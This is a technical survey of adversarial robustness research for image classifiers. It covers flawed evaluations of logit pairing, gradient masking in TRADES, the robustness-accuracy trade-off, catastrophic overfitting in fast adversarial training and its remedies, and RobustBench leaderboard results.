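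Adversarial logit pairing appeared to greatly improve robustness on ImageNet. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255, the best earlier defence had 1.5% accuracy under white-box attack. PGD training on clean and adversarial images raised this to 3.9%, and adding logit pairing raised it to 27.9%, with 72% accuracy on clean images.

Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reduced the accuracy to 0.6% by running ordinary PGD for more steps. The released test code used 20 steps by default, and raising this to 100 already lowered accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps, the attack made the model give the attacker's chosen wrong answer on 98.6% of images.

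Engstrom and colleagues tested the ImageNet model released with the code. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but told them that the published figures came from other, unreleased models. Engstrom and colleagues' 0.6% is therefore not a direct retest of the published 27.9%.

### What misled the first test

The original test used attacks of at most 10 steps, each changing a colour value by at most 2 levels. Such an attack can move a value by at most 20 levels, but the allowed range is 32 levels wide, from 16 below the original value to 16 above. If the random start puts a value at one end of the range, the attack can't reach the other end. The attack could therefore fail on some images even if the loss were perfectly smooth.

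Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around test images and found that logit pairing sometimes lowered it close to the clean image and made the surface bumpier. PGD therefore needed more steps to find adversarial examples, but they still existed. With perturbations of up to 16/255, the defended network was about as easy to fool as an undefended one.

They also found two faults in the training set-up. The objective included the loss on clean images, so it did not minimise the worst-case loss, and minimising that loss was the reason to expect robustness from PGD training. The training attacks were also targeted, so each one pushed the image towards a particular wrong class instead of away from the correct one. Kannan and colleagues had followed Athalye and colleagues' advice to use targeted attacks for ImageNet, because an untargeted attack may only change the predicted label from one breed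 of dog to a very similar one. But that advice was about measuring attacks. A defence that resists only targeted attacks is weaker, because the attacker can usually choose from many other wrong classes.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, pointed out that the model Engstrom and colleagues had tested combined logit pairing with clean training only, while Kannan and colleagues had mainly recommended combining it with adversarial training. They trained both kinds and attacked them with up to 400 steps and 100 random starts on Tiny ImageNet:

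| Training | Clean | 10 steps | Strongest attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Released model, logit pairing on clean training | 72.0% | 31.8% | 3.6% |
| Half clean, half adversarial | 46.3% | 25.1% | 9.4% |
| The same with logit pairing | 45.2% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Adversarial only | 41.2% | 25.5% | 16.3% |
| The same with logit pairing | 37.0% | 25.4% | 16.5% |

The least robust of these models ranks first under the 10-step attack. Logit pairing seems to help when half the training images are clean, but it adds only 0.2 points to purely adversarial training and lowers clean accuracy by 4.2 points. On MNIST, logit pairing without the usual adversarial loss did about as well as adversarial training (88.9% against 88.0%). Mosbach and colleagues could not rule out that some of the gains came from a distorted loss surface.

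Two other methods from the original paper need less computation because they don't use attacks during training, but both failed against stronger attacks. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the scores of two randomly chosen clean images, and logit squeezing penalises large scores. On MNIST, logit squeezing had 70.6% accuracy under PGD with the usual settings, 39.0% with more and larger steps, and 5.0% with 10,000 random starts. For some images, only a few of those starts led to an adversarial example.

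Logit squeezing still had 54.1% accuracy under SPSA. People often use SPSA to check for gradient masking, but it missed most of the masking here. An attack that follows estimated gradients can get stuck on a bumpy loss surface, just as PGD does.

### Gradient masking in some TRADES runs

Because TRADES resembles logit pairing, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, looked for the same fault in it. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 many times with $\beta = 3$, changing only the random seed. Two of the runs ended like this:

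| Run | Clean | 10-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Masked | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The masked run scores higher on clean images and under PGD, but it is only half as robust. Square Attack should not reduce accuracy by 16 points more than PGD does unless the model's gradients are misleading. The usual practice of keeping the version of the model with the best PGD accuracy favours masked versions.

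Li and colleagues counted a run as masked if its PGD accuracy was at least 8 points above its accuracy under Square Attack. With a learning rate of 0.1, the number of masked runs out of 10 was:

| $\beta$ | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 removed the problem at $\beta = 3$ but not at $\beta = 1$. Masking was much rarer on CIFAR-10, with one masked run out of six at $\beta = 1$ and none at 3 or 6. The original CIFAR-10 result with $\beta = 6$ is therefore not in doubt, and evaluation with AutoAttack had already confirmed most of it.

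When gradient masking began, training accuracy on the altered images rose sharply and sometimes exceeded accuracy on the clean ones. An attack should never raise accuracy, so the inner search had stopped working. Li and colleagues argue that the search pushes the model's outputs on clean and altered images apart while the weight update pulls them together, both without reference to the label, and that the model can settle where gradient-based searches find almost no difference between them. The gradient of the KL term spiked when masking began, while the gradient of the ordinary loss stayed steady.

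Some runs recovered by themselves after one unusually large weight update. Li and colleagues imitated this by checking after each epoch how well the attack had converged and, if it had converged badly, adding Gaussian noise to the first ten batches of the next epoch. With the same seeds, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.92% to 19.99%, about the same as in normal runs.

### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

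Raising $\beta$ in TRADES increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. Training directly on adversarial examples usually lowers clean accuracy too, and researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable or a fault of current methods.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a problem where no classifier can be both robust and accurate. The label is 1 or −1. One feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of the other $d$ features is almost pure noise, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of $\eta$ times the label, where $\eta$ is small.

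When $\eta = 0.03$, the average of 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move that mean to −0.03 times the label, which reduces accuracy to about 0.1%. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

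No classifier can combine the advantages of the two. After the attack, an input of class 1 with a correct strong feature looks exactly like an unaltered input of class −1 with a wrong one. Those unaltered inputs make up 5% of class −1, and a classifier has to get most of them right to exceed 95% accuracy by much. But whenever it gets one right, it misclassifies the attacked input that looks the same, and such attacked inputs make up 95% of class 1. A classifier with a clean error rate of $\delta$ therefore has a robust accuracy of at most $19\delta$. With 99% clean accuracy, robust accuracy is at most 19%, and with 96% it is at most 76%.

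More data would not help, because the conflict is in the distribution itself. Tsipras and colleagues also found a matching pattern in real images. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training examples, especially on MNIST, but reduced it with the full datasets. They attribute this to weak, easily altered features, which make ordinary models more accurate but which robust training stops them from using.

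Zhang and colleagues gave a simpler example that divides the line from 0 to 1 into stripes of width $\varepsilon$ with alternating labels. The perfect classifier has no ordinary errors, but an attacker can always move an input into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an ordinary error and a robust error of 50%, so it counts as more robust.

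This example looks odd because an input moved into the next stripe belongs to the other class. The perfect classifier labels it correctly, but the definition of robust error still requires the old label. Pang and colleagues argue that a similar fault in the definition causes part of the conflict. The usual robust error compares the model's output at the altered image with the true class probabilities at the original. Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 90% at one image and 70% at a slightly blurrier one nearby. A model that outputs exactly these probabilities is perfect by the ordinary measure, but the robust error counts the difference between them as a divergence of 0.12.

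Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares the model's output on the altered image with the true probabilities for that same image. A model that matches the true probabilities everywhere has zero error on both measures, so the conflict disappears by definition.

Nobody knows the true probabilities for real images, so training can't minimise SCORE directly. But if a distance metric replaces the KL divergence, SCORE differs from the usual robust error by at most a constant $C$, which measures how much the true probabilities vary within the perturbation budget. Lowering the usual robust error therefore also lowers an upper limit on SCORE. Once the usual error falls below $C$, however, the model is smoother than the true probabilities. In a one-dimensional example with $C \approx 0.12$, SCORE began to rise at about that point while the usual error kept falling. Pang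 and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation for robust overfitting.

SCORE doesn't refute the argument of Tsipras and colleagues, because Pang and colleagues assume that the most likely class stays the same within the attacker's budget, even if its probability changes. In the problem with many weak features and in the striped example, the most likely class does change. The dispute is therefore partly about whether it changes for real images. At a budget of 8/255, people can nearly always still recognise the object, which favours Pang and colleagues' assumption. Tsipras and colleagues reply that even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, current models may depend on features that an attacker can change, and would lose accuracy without them.

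Pang and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with the squared difference between the probabilities. For TRADES with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy from 81.47% to 83.50%, and accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.14% to 49.44%. With a larger network and a million generated training images, clean accuracy rose from 85.97% to 88.10% and robust accuracy from 60.73% to 61.51%.

So at least 2 points of the clean accuracy that TRADES gave up were avoidable. The result is weaker evidence for the theory behind SCORE, because the plain distances that the theory starts from worked badly, and the squared error may simply be easier to train with. On the larger network, changing $\beta$ between 2 and 4 still moved clean and robust accuracy in opposite directions. Pang and colleagues accept that a trade-off remains in practice and attribute it to limited training data.

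## Sudden collapse of one-step adversarial training and the gradient-alignment penalty

Training against a one-step attack takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training, while training against ten-step PGD takes about eleven times as much. But one-step training is unreliable, and the model often ends up resisting the attack used in training while stronger attacks fool it on every image.

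### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, extended one-step adversarial training from small datasets to ImageNet. They trained an Inception v3 network on batches that were half clean and half adversarial. When they used FGSM for both training and testing, the network correctly classified 76.6% of clean images and 86.2% to 88.7% of FGSM images, depending on the perturbation budget, so the attack made the images easier to classify.

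FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, so the pattern it adds to the image depends on that label. Kurakin and colleagues argue that a single step is simple and predictable enough for the network to recognise this pattern and infer the label from it, which they call label leaking. They define a label as leaked if the network classifies the attacked image correctly when the attack used the true label, but misclassifies it when the attack did not.

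The effect disappeared with iterative attacks, whose output is more varied, and with one-step attacks that don't use the label. Kurakin and colleagues therefore switched to a step towards the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability. When they trained and tested with this attack, accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 72.0% to 73.4% under attack.

That corrected the measurement but left the network vulnerable to iterative attacks. At a budget of 16 colour levels, a network trained this way had 73.9% accuracy against the one-step attack but 1.5% against its iterative version, compared with 0.7% for an undefended network.

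### Training that weakens the attack

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained why one-step training can fail to make a network robust. It lowers the loss only at the point the attack reaches, so the network can learn to make its gradient at the clean image point away from directions where the loss is high. For example, the loss might rise steeply to the left of an image, while a small bump beside the image makes the gradient point right. FGSM would then move right by the full budget and miss the high loss on the left. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score in a way its designer did not intend.

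They found clear signs of this in Kurakin and colleagues' network. The one-step attack reached on average 19% of the iterative attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained network. The trained network's gradients pointed in unhelpful directions, though they were large enough to use, with an average norm of 0.17 compared with 0.10 for the ordinary network. Perturbations made with them were also weaker against other networks, causing a 31.1% error rate on an undefended Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for those from the ordinary Inception v3.

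Adding a small random step before the gradient step raised the trained network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack that took two gradient steps from the clean image produced an error rate of only 58.3%, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the gradients near the image were worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples.

Their remedy was to take some of the adversarial examples from other networks. In ensemble adversarial training, each batch uses an attack on either the current model or one of several fixed, pretrained models. Training can't weaken the attacks on the fixed models, because their weights never change. The method worked well against transferred attacks. For an Inception ResNet v2 network, the highest error rate over a set of attacks made on other networks was 44.4% with no defence, 34.5% with one-step training and 27.0% with ensemble training. The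 ensemble-trained network came first among 70 submissions in the opening round of a 2017 competition, where attackers had no access to the defended models.

However, ensemble training defended against white-box iterative attacks no better than one-step training did. An attacker who can compute the defended network's gradients does not have to rely on perturbations generated from other networks.

### A random start, and robust training in minutes

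In 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter revived one-step training in *Fast is better than free*. Their attack starts from a random point $\eta$ within the budget instead of from the clean image:

$$\delta = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\eta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x + \eta, y)\big),\; -\varepsilon,\; \varepsilon\Big)$$

Tramèr and colleagues had already tried training with a random step on MNIST, but their network had only 18% accuracy under PGD. They moved every pixel by the same amount, up or down, and used a shorter gradient step. Wong and colleagues drew each pixel's starting change from the whole range between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ and used a full step. In their comparison on MNIST, over ten runs each, the earlier method averaged 34.58% accuracy and varied enormously between runs, while the new one averaged 86.21% and barely varied.

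On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 levels, small changes to the attack decided whether training worked at all. Robust accuracy is under 50-step PGD with 10 restarts:

| Attack used in training | Clean | Robust | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the clean image, step of 8 levels | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| Random start, step of 8 levels | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| Random start, step of 10 levels | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
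| Random start, step of 16 levels | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues' method matches the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published for PGD training, but it is more than 4 percentage points behind PGD training that uses the same modern techniques. Their claim that it is as effective as PGD training therefore holds only against the older result.

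Wong and colleagues' best-known result is a CIFAR-10 network with 45% robust accuracy after 6 minutes of training on one consumer graphics card. Mądry and colleagues' published code, which trains a different network, took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware. Wong and colleagues also used half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, which greatly reduces the number of epochs needed. With the same two changes, seven-step PGD training reached 45% in 17 minutes, so most of the difference is not due to the one-step attack.

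On ImageNet, 12 hours of training on four such cards gave 43.4% robust accuracy at 2/255 and 30.2% at 4/255. Shafahi and colleagues' method, which reuses each backward pass, took 52 hours to reach about the same robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was 3 to 5 points higher.

For small MNIST networks and a budget of 0.1, Wong and colleagues could compute the exact robust accuracy. It was 96.8% after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training, so the robustness was not an artefact of weak attacks, at least on MNIST.

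### What happens at the collapse

The two zeros in the table result from a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. A network that has been gaining robustness for many epochs loses all of it within one or two. Accuracy under PGD falls to zero on both training and test images, whereas in robust overfitting it declines slowly and only on test images.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded one such collapse in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255. Until about epoch 23, FGSM and PGD were almost equally strong attacks, with the average PGD loss never more than 5% above the FGSM loss. Then accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, about as high as such networks score on clean images. Someone monitoring only accuracy under FGSM would have seen a large improvement.

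The collapse is easy to detect with a stronger attack. Wong and colleagues ran five-step PGD on a single batch of training images after each epoch and stopped training when accuracy dropped. For plain FGSM training, this produced a network with 38.86% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was only 71.14% because training had ended too early.

In *SORA*, presented at ICML in 2026, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues tested a collapsed network trained at 8/255 with FGSM steps of different lengths. Accuracy was high for a step of 6/255 but dropped sharply for a step of 2/255, although a smaller change should do less harm. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network has learned to handle changes of particular sizes. Kurakin and colleagues had noticed something similar in 2016, when networks trained with one fixed budget were robust only at that budget. They solved this by drawing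 a random budget for each training image.

### Gradients that stop agreeing

To see why FGSM stopped working, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the epoch of the collapse, its average fell from 0.95 to 0.05, so the gradient at the clean image no longer gave any useful information about the loss a few levels away.

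They reproduced the collapse in a network with a single layer of four filters, small enough to inspect. One filter had turned into an edge detector of a kind known to amplify noise, and its weights had grown much larger than the others'. Even slight noise in the image switched on many of this filter's ReLU units, which changed the gradient completely. Setting the filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks they could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

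This diagnosis also suggested a new reason why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues had thought that it gives the network more varied examples, since plain FGSM always changes every value by the full budget. To test this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained on ten-step PGD examples after pushing every change to the full budget. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so variety was not essential.

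They argued that the random start works by making the perturbation shorter. Clipping removes part of many steps, and the root-mean-square change per value is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}\varepsilon^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2 - \tfrac{1}{6\varepsilon}\alpha^3}$$

With the recommended step of $\alpha = 1.25\varepsilon$, this is about $0.89\varepsilon$, or 7.1 levels for a budget of 8. A straight-line approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. When both methods used early stopping, plain FGSM with a step of 7 levels did about as well as the random start, with 45.35% against 45.60%. The shorter distance also explains why a random start only postpones the problem. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training worked up to a budget of 6/255, and the random start extended this to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero again at 10/255.

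### The GradAlign penalty

Researchers had already tried to repair one-step training with penalties. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) proposed three and reported that they gave robustness to multi-step attacks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's penalty, GradAlign, came a few months later and acts directly on the quantity that collapses. Training minimises the loss on FGSM examples plus

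$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x + \eta, y)\big)\Big]$$

where $\eta$ is a random point within the budget, and the cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths.

For example, an input with two values might have a gradient of $(3, 4)$ at the clean image. If the gradient at the random point is $(4, 3)$, the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is $24/25 = 0.96$ and the penalty, one minus the cosine, is 0.04. If it is $(4, -3)$, the dot product is 0 and the penalty is 1. FGSM also chooses a poor step in this second case. With a budget of 0.1, it moves the input by $(0.1, 0.1)$, which raises the loss by only 0.1 where the gradient is $(4, -3)$, whereas a step of $(0.1, -0.1)$ would raise it by 0.7.

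The penalty ignores the length of the gradients. A gradient of $(40, 30)$ at the random point gives the same penalty of 0.04 as $(4, 3)$, although the loss there is ten times as steep. CURE, which penalises the squared difference between two gradients, would give 2 for $(4, 3)$ and 2,045 for $(40, 30)$. GradAlign doesn't need to penalise steepness because the adversarial loss already does, since FGSM finds steep directions well as long as the gradient doesn't change direction.

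These are the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, under 50-step PGD with 10 restarts:

| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| Two-step PGD | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| Two-step PGD with GradAlign | 47.76% | 29.80% |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.04% | 33.24% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse even at budgets of 24/255 and 32/255, where robust accuracy was 17.07% and 12.93%, though the networks also misclassified most clean images. At budgets up to 6/255, where plain FGSM training doesn't collapse, all the methods did about equally well.

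The two-step rows are the best evidence of what the penalty does. At 8/255, two-step training is stable and adding GradAlign makes no real difference. At 16/255, two-step training often collapses, and the penalty adds 20 points. So GradAlign contributes little robustness of its own. It keeps the loss close enough to linear for a short attack to find damaging changes, and training on those changes makes the network robust. The gradient and curvature penalties in earlier sections were instead meant to replace the attack.

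A penalty on the size of the gradient works less well than the gradient-alignment penalty. FGSM training with the size penalty reached 46.69% robust accuracy at 8/255, but at 16/255 it averaged 13.64%, with large differences between runs.

Under AutoAttack, GradAlign's accuracy was 44.54% at 8/255 and 20.56% at 16/255. The first figure is 3 points below its accuracy under PGD, which is a normal gap for adversarially trained networks. The second is more than 8 points below, so PGD probably overstates robustness at the larger budget. Without the AutoAttack result for ten-step training at 16/255, it is hard to know whether GradAlign causes the larger gap.

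GradAlign also loses most of the savings from one-step training, because double backpropagation makes it about three times as slow as FGSM alone. It is still faster than ten-step PGD training, but two-step PGD training takes about half as much computation as GradAlign and is slightly more robust at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The penalty is therefore most useful at larger perturbation budgets.

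### Stronger noise instead of a penalty

de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, prevented the collapse without a second differentiation. Their method, N-FGSM, adds strong random noise to the image and then takes an ordinary FGSM step from there:

$$x' = x + \eta + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x + \eta, y)\big), \qquad \eta \text{ uniform in } [-2\varepsilon,\, 2\varepsilon]$$

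The noise is up to twice the budget, and the method doesn't clip the result back to within $\varepsilon$ of the clean image. Clipping would often cancel the FGSM step. Suppose the budget is 8 levels, the noise raises a pixel value by 12 and the FGSM step raises it by 8 more. Clipping would reduce the total increase from 20 to 8, but it would also reduce the noise alone to 8, so the FGSM step would have no effect.

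N-FGSM matched or beat GradAlign's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN with a third of the computation. It also stayed stable at larger perturbation budgets, where two-step PGD training collapsed. The noise was essential, because lengthening the FGSM step without it still led to zero robust accuracy. Noise alone gave no significant robustness to larger attacks.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a random start helps by shortening the perturbation. If the noise and the gradient's sign are independent, the root-mean-square perturbation in N-FGSM is about $1.53\varepsilon$, or 12.2 levels for a budget of 8, compared with 7.1 for Wong and colleagues' method. De Jorge and colleagues found that N-FGSM training made the loss surface about as smooth as GradAlign did, and suggest that strong noise acts as an implicit penalty. This fits Bishop's result that training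 on noisy inputs penalises the derivatives of the network's output. Shortening the step and smoothing the loss may both work because each makes the straight-line approximation more accurate over the distance the attack covers.

Ten-step PGD training remained more robust than N-FGSM, and the gap widened as the perturbation budget grew. N-FGSM also needs tuning. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, a wider network needed noise four times as large as the budget.

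Chance also seems to affect when the collapse happens. On ImageNet at 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw training with a random start collapse to 0.1% while plain FGSM training kept 20.6%. De Jorge and colleagues saw the opposite, with 16.49% for the random start and 0.08% for plain FGSM. ImageNet runs take a lot of compute, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat theirs with other random seeds.

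### Adapting the step to the curvature

The most recent remedies change the length of the attack step during training. *SORA* cites a 2025 method by Zhao and colleagues that chooses a step for each image, according to how similar the random noise is to the gradient's direction. SORA itself estimates how far the attack can go before the loss stops rising. Let $p$ be the signs of the gradient $g$ at the start of the step, and $g'$ the gradient at the end. The ratio

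$$v = \frac{p \cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

compares the slope along the step at its end with the slope at its start. If the loss is straight, $v = 1$. If the slope has fallen by half after a step of length $\alpha$, it will reach zero after $2\alpha$, assuming that it keeps falling at the same rate. In general the peak is at $\alpha/(1 - v)$. SORA keeps a running average of $v$ over batches and sets the longest allowed step to

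$$\alpha^* = \min\left(2\varepsilon,\; \frac{0.02}{1 - v}\right)$$

SORA then draws a separate step size between 0 and $\alpha^*$ for each colour value. With a budget of 8/255, $\alpha^*$ is 16 levels when $v$ is above about 0.68, 10 levels when $v$ is 0.5 and 5 levels when $v$ is 0. Training with SORA takes little more computation than training with FGSM.

On CIFAR-10 the step was nearly always at its maximum, which suggests that the loss stayed fairly straight and there was little to adapt to. The method made a much bigger difference on PathMNIST, a dataset of small medical images. These are the results for a ResNet-18 at 8/255, with clean accuracy first and accuracy under AutoAttack second:

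| Training | PathMNIST | ImageNet-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 36.54% / 0.42% | 15.98% / 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% / 1.90% | 49.38% / 15.52% |
| AAER | 81.43% / 1.89% | 48.26% / 17.18% |
| SORA | 84.88% / 35.54% | 57.26% / 18.56% |

AAER, a penalty introduced in 2024, targets adversarial examples that have a lower loss than the clean image. ImageNet-100 is a smaller version of ImageNet.

N-FGSM's failure on PathMNIST shows that a remedy tuned on CIFAR-10 may not prevent the collapse elsewhere. Teymourian and colleagues used one fixed configuration per method, which could favour their own method. They searched for better settings for the older methods, but found none that worked on PathMNIST without doing much worse on other datasets. Some slower methods, including ELLE, stayed robust on PathMNIST.

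Teymourian and colleagues credit both the adaptive step and the variety of step sizes, but their tests on PathMNIST support the adaptive step much more strongly. Removing it lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random sampling lowered accuracy only to 45.35%.

Differences in networks, training schedules and extra data make many published comparisons of fast adversarial training methods unreliable. Pan and Yao's *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) compares more than twenty of these methods on identical networks, with the same training settings and no data beyond the original training set.

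## RobustBench: the accuracy reached by 2026 and its costs

RobustBench ranks models by accuracy under one standard attack, regardless of their network, training data or amount of computation. The rankings show how robust image classifiers have become. They are less useful for identifying which training method produced the improvement, because the leading models are also larger than the older ones and were trained on far more images.

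### Rules and standings

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, set three conditions for listing a defence:

- Its gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero.
- It uses no randomness, so the same image always gives the same output.
- It does not run an optimisation procedure while classifying an image.

Defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust. The rules also exclude randomised smoothing, although it has a mathematical guarantee.

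RobustBench uses adaptive attacks as a supplement to AutoAttack, because they are time-consuming and cannot be standardised. It ranks models by the lowest accuracy that any accepted attack has reached. One CIFAR-10 entry, for example, added a component based on differential equations to an adversarially trained network and scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. Also testing it on adversarial examples made for the original network lowered its score to 64.20%, below the original network's 66.56%.

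There are four main tracks. These were the leaders in April 2026, with clean accuracy first and best known robust accuracy second:

| Track | Most robust entry | Entry with the highest clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 93.68% / 73.71% | 95.23% / 68.06% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 95.54% / 84.97% | 95.74% / 82.32% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 75.22% / 42.66% | 85.21% / 38.72% |
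| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 78.62% / 59.68% | 81.48% / 58.50% |

The leaderboard has moved little in recent years. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* dated its newest model to 2024.

Except on the $\ell_2$ track, the entries with the highest clean accuracy combine the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one. On CIFAR-100, one such mixture, MixedNUTS, has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is almost 8 points higher than that of the most robust single network, while its robust accuracy is less than 1 point lower. But it runs two networks on every image, and RobustBench lists it as using extra training data.

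The ImageNet leader is also well short of the best published result, which comes from a model that RobustBench does not list. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reported 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above the previous record. The model has about a billion weights and was trained on DataComp-1B, a collection of about a billion images. Most of the training used small images and weak attacks, and a shorter final stage used full-size images and stronger attacks.

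### MeanSparse and the 75.28% record

An often-quoted figure for CIFAR-10 is 75.28%, from a WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse. (The numbers in such names give the network's depth and width.) MeanSparse inserts an operation next to the activation functions of a trained network. The operation replaces any internal value close to its feature's average with that average and leaves other values unchanged. If a feature averages 0.5 and the threshold is 0.2, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.5, but 0.8 stays at 0.8. The idea is that small variations around the average do little for accuracy but give an attacker something to exploit.

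This operation is flat near the average, so its derivative there is zero and an ordinary gradient attack gets no gradient through it. Attackers normally substitute a smooth approximation on the backward pass, as Athalye and colleagues did against other defences. RobustBench reports that combining this with AutoAttack's two versions of PGD lowered the accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%. The same network without MeanSparse has 73.71%.

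The pattern holds on every track:

| Network | Without MeanSparse | With it, AutoAttack | With it, best known attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-10 ($\ell_2$), WideResNet-70-16 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

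MeanSparse appears to add between 1 and 3 points under AutoAttack, but the adaptive attack removes all of them. The final figures give no evidence of a gain, though they don't prove that MeanSparse does harm, because the original networks have mostly faced weaker tests. VanillaBench ranks models by AutoAttack accuracy alone, so it still lists MeanSparse as the most robust on all four tracks.

### The training losses behind the top ten

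RobustBench does not list training losses, but the ten leading CIFAR-10 entries are all known to belong to the TRADES family. Six are networks trained with TRADES or a close variant, such as one that splits the KL divergence into two parts and modifies them. The other four build on such networks, two with MeanSparse and two by mixing in an ordinary network.

Eight of the top ten ImageNet entries rely on direct adversarial training. Five are networks trained directly on PGD-style examples, and three build on such networks. The other two, including the leader, use MIMIR, which first trains the network to fill in hidden parts of images and then fine-tunes it adversarially.

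So neither loss is always better, which fits the small differences that earlier controlled comparisons found between direct training and TRADES. The ten CIFAR-10 entries are also far from independent evidence for TRADES, because researchers tend to start from the previous record holder's recipe and change one part, usually not the loss.

No entry in either top ten uses a penalty alone. The highest-ranked entries that do are two ImageNet transformers, in 13th and 15th place, which Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained with the input-gradient penalty. The larger one, a Swin-L, has 53.82% robust accuracy, about 6 points below the leader with the same architecture. Its clean accuracy of 79.36% is slightly higher than the leader's and the second highest among the track's robust entries.

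On CIFAR-10 the penalties have done worse. LLR and CURE are far down the ranking, and *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2020), which trains a network's input gradients to resemble natural images, has only 0.26% robust accuracy. However, none of these networks was as large as the current leaders or had their training images. Every record-setting network so far was trained on adversarial examples, but the ranking can't show how much of the lead depends on them.

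### Larger networks and generated images

The effect of extra images is easiest to see with the network held fixed. These are all WideResNet-70-16 entries on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of its own:

| Additional training images | Year | Clean | Robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Extra photographs | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 1 million synthetic | 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
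| 100 million synthetic | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million synthetic, better generator | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The synthetic images come from diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in small steps. Such a model can learn from CIFAR-10's own training images, so RobustBench does not count its output as extra data. A hundred million synthetic images gave about the same robustness as the extra photographs. The quality of the generator seems to matter more than the number of images, since the 2023 network did much better with half as many. The training recipes also changed between the papers, so the images do not account for all of that gain.

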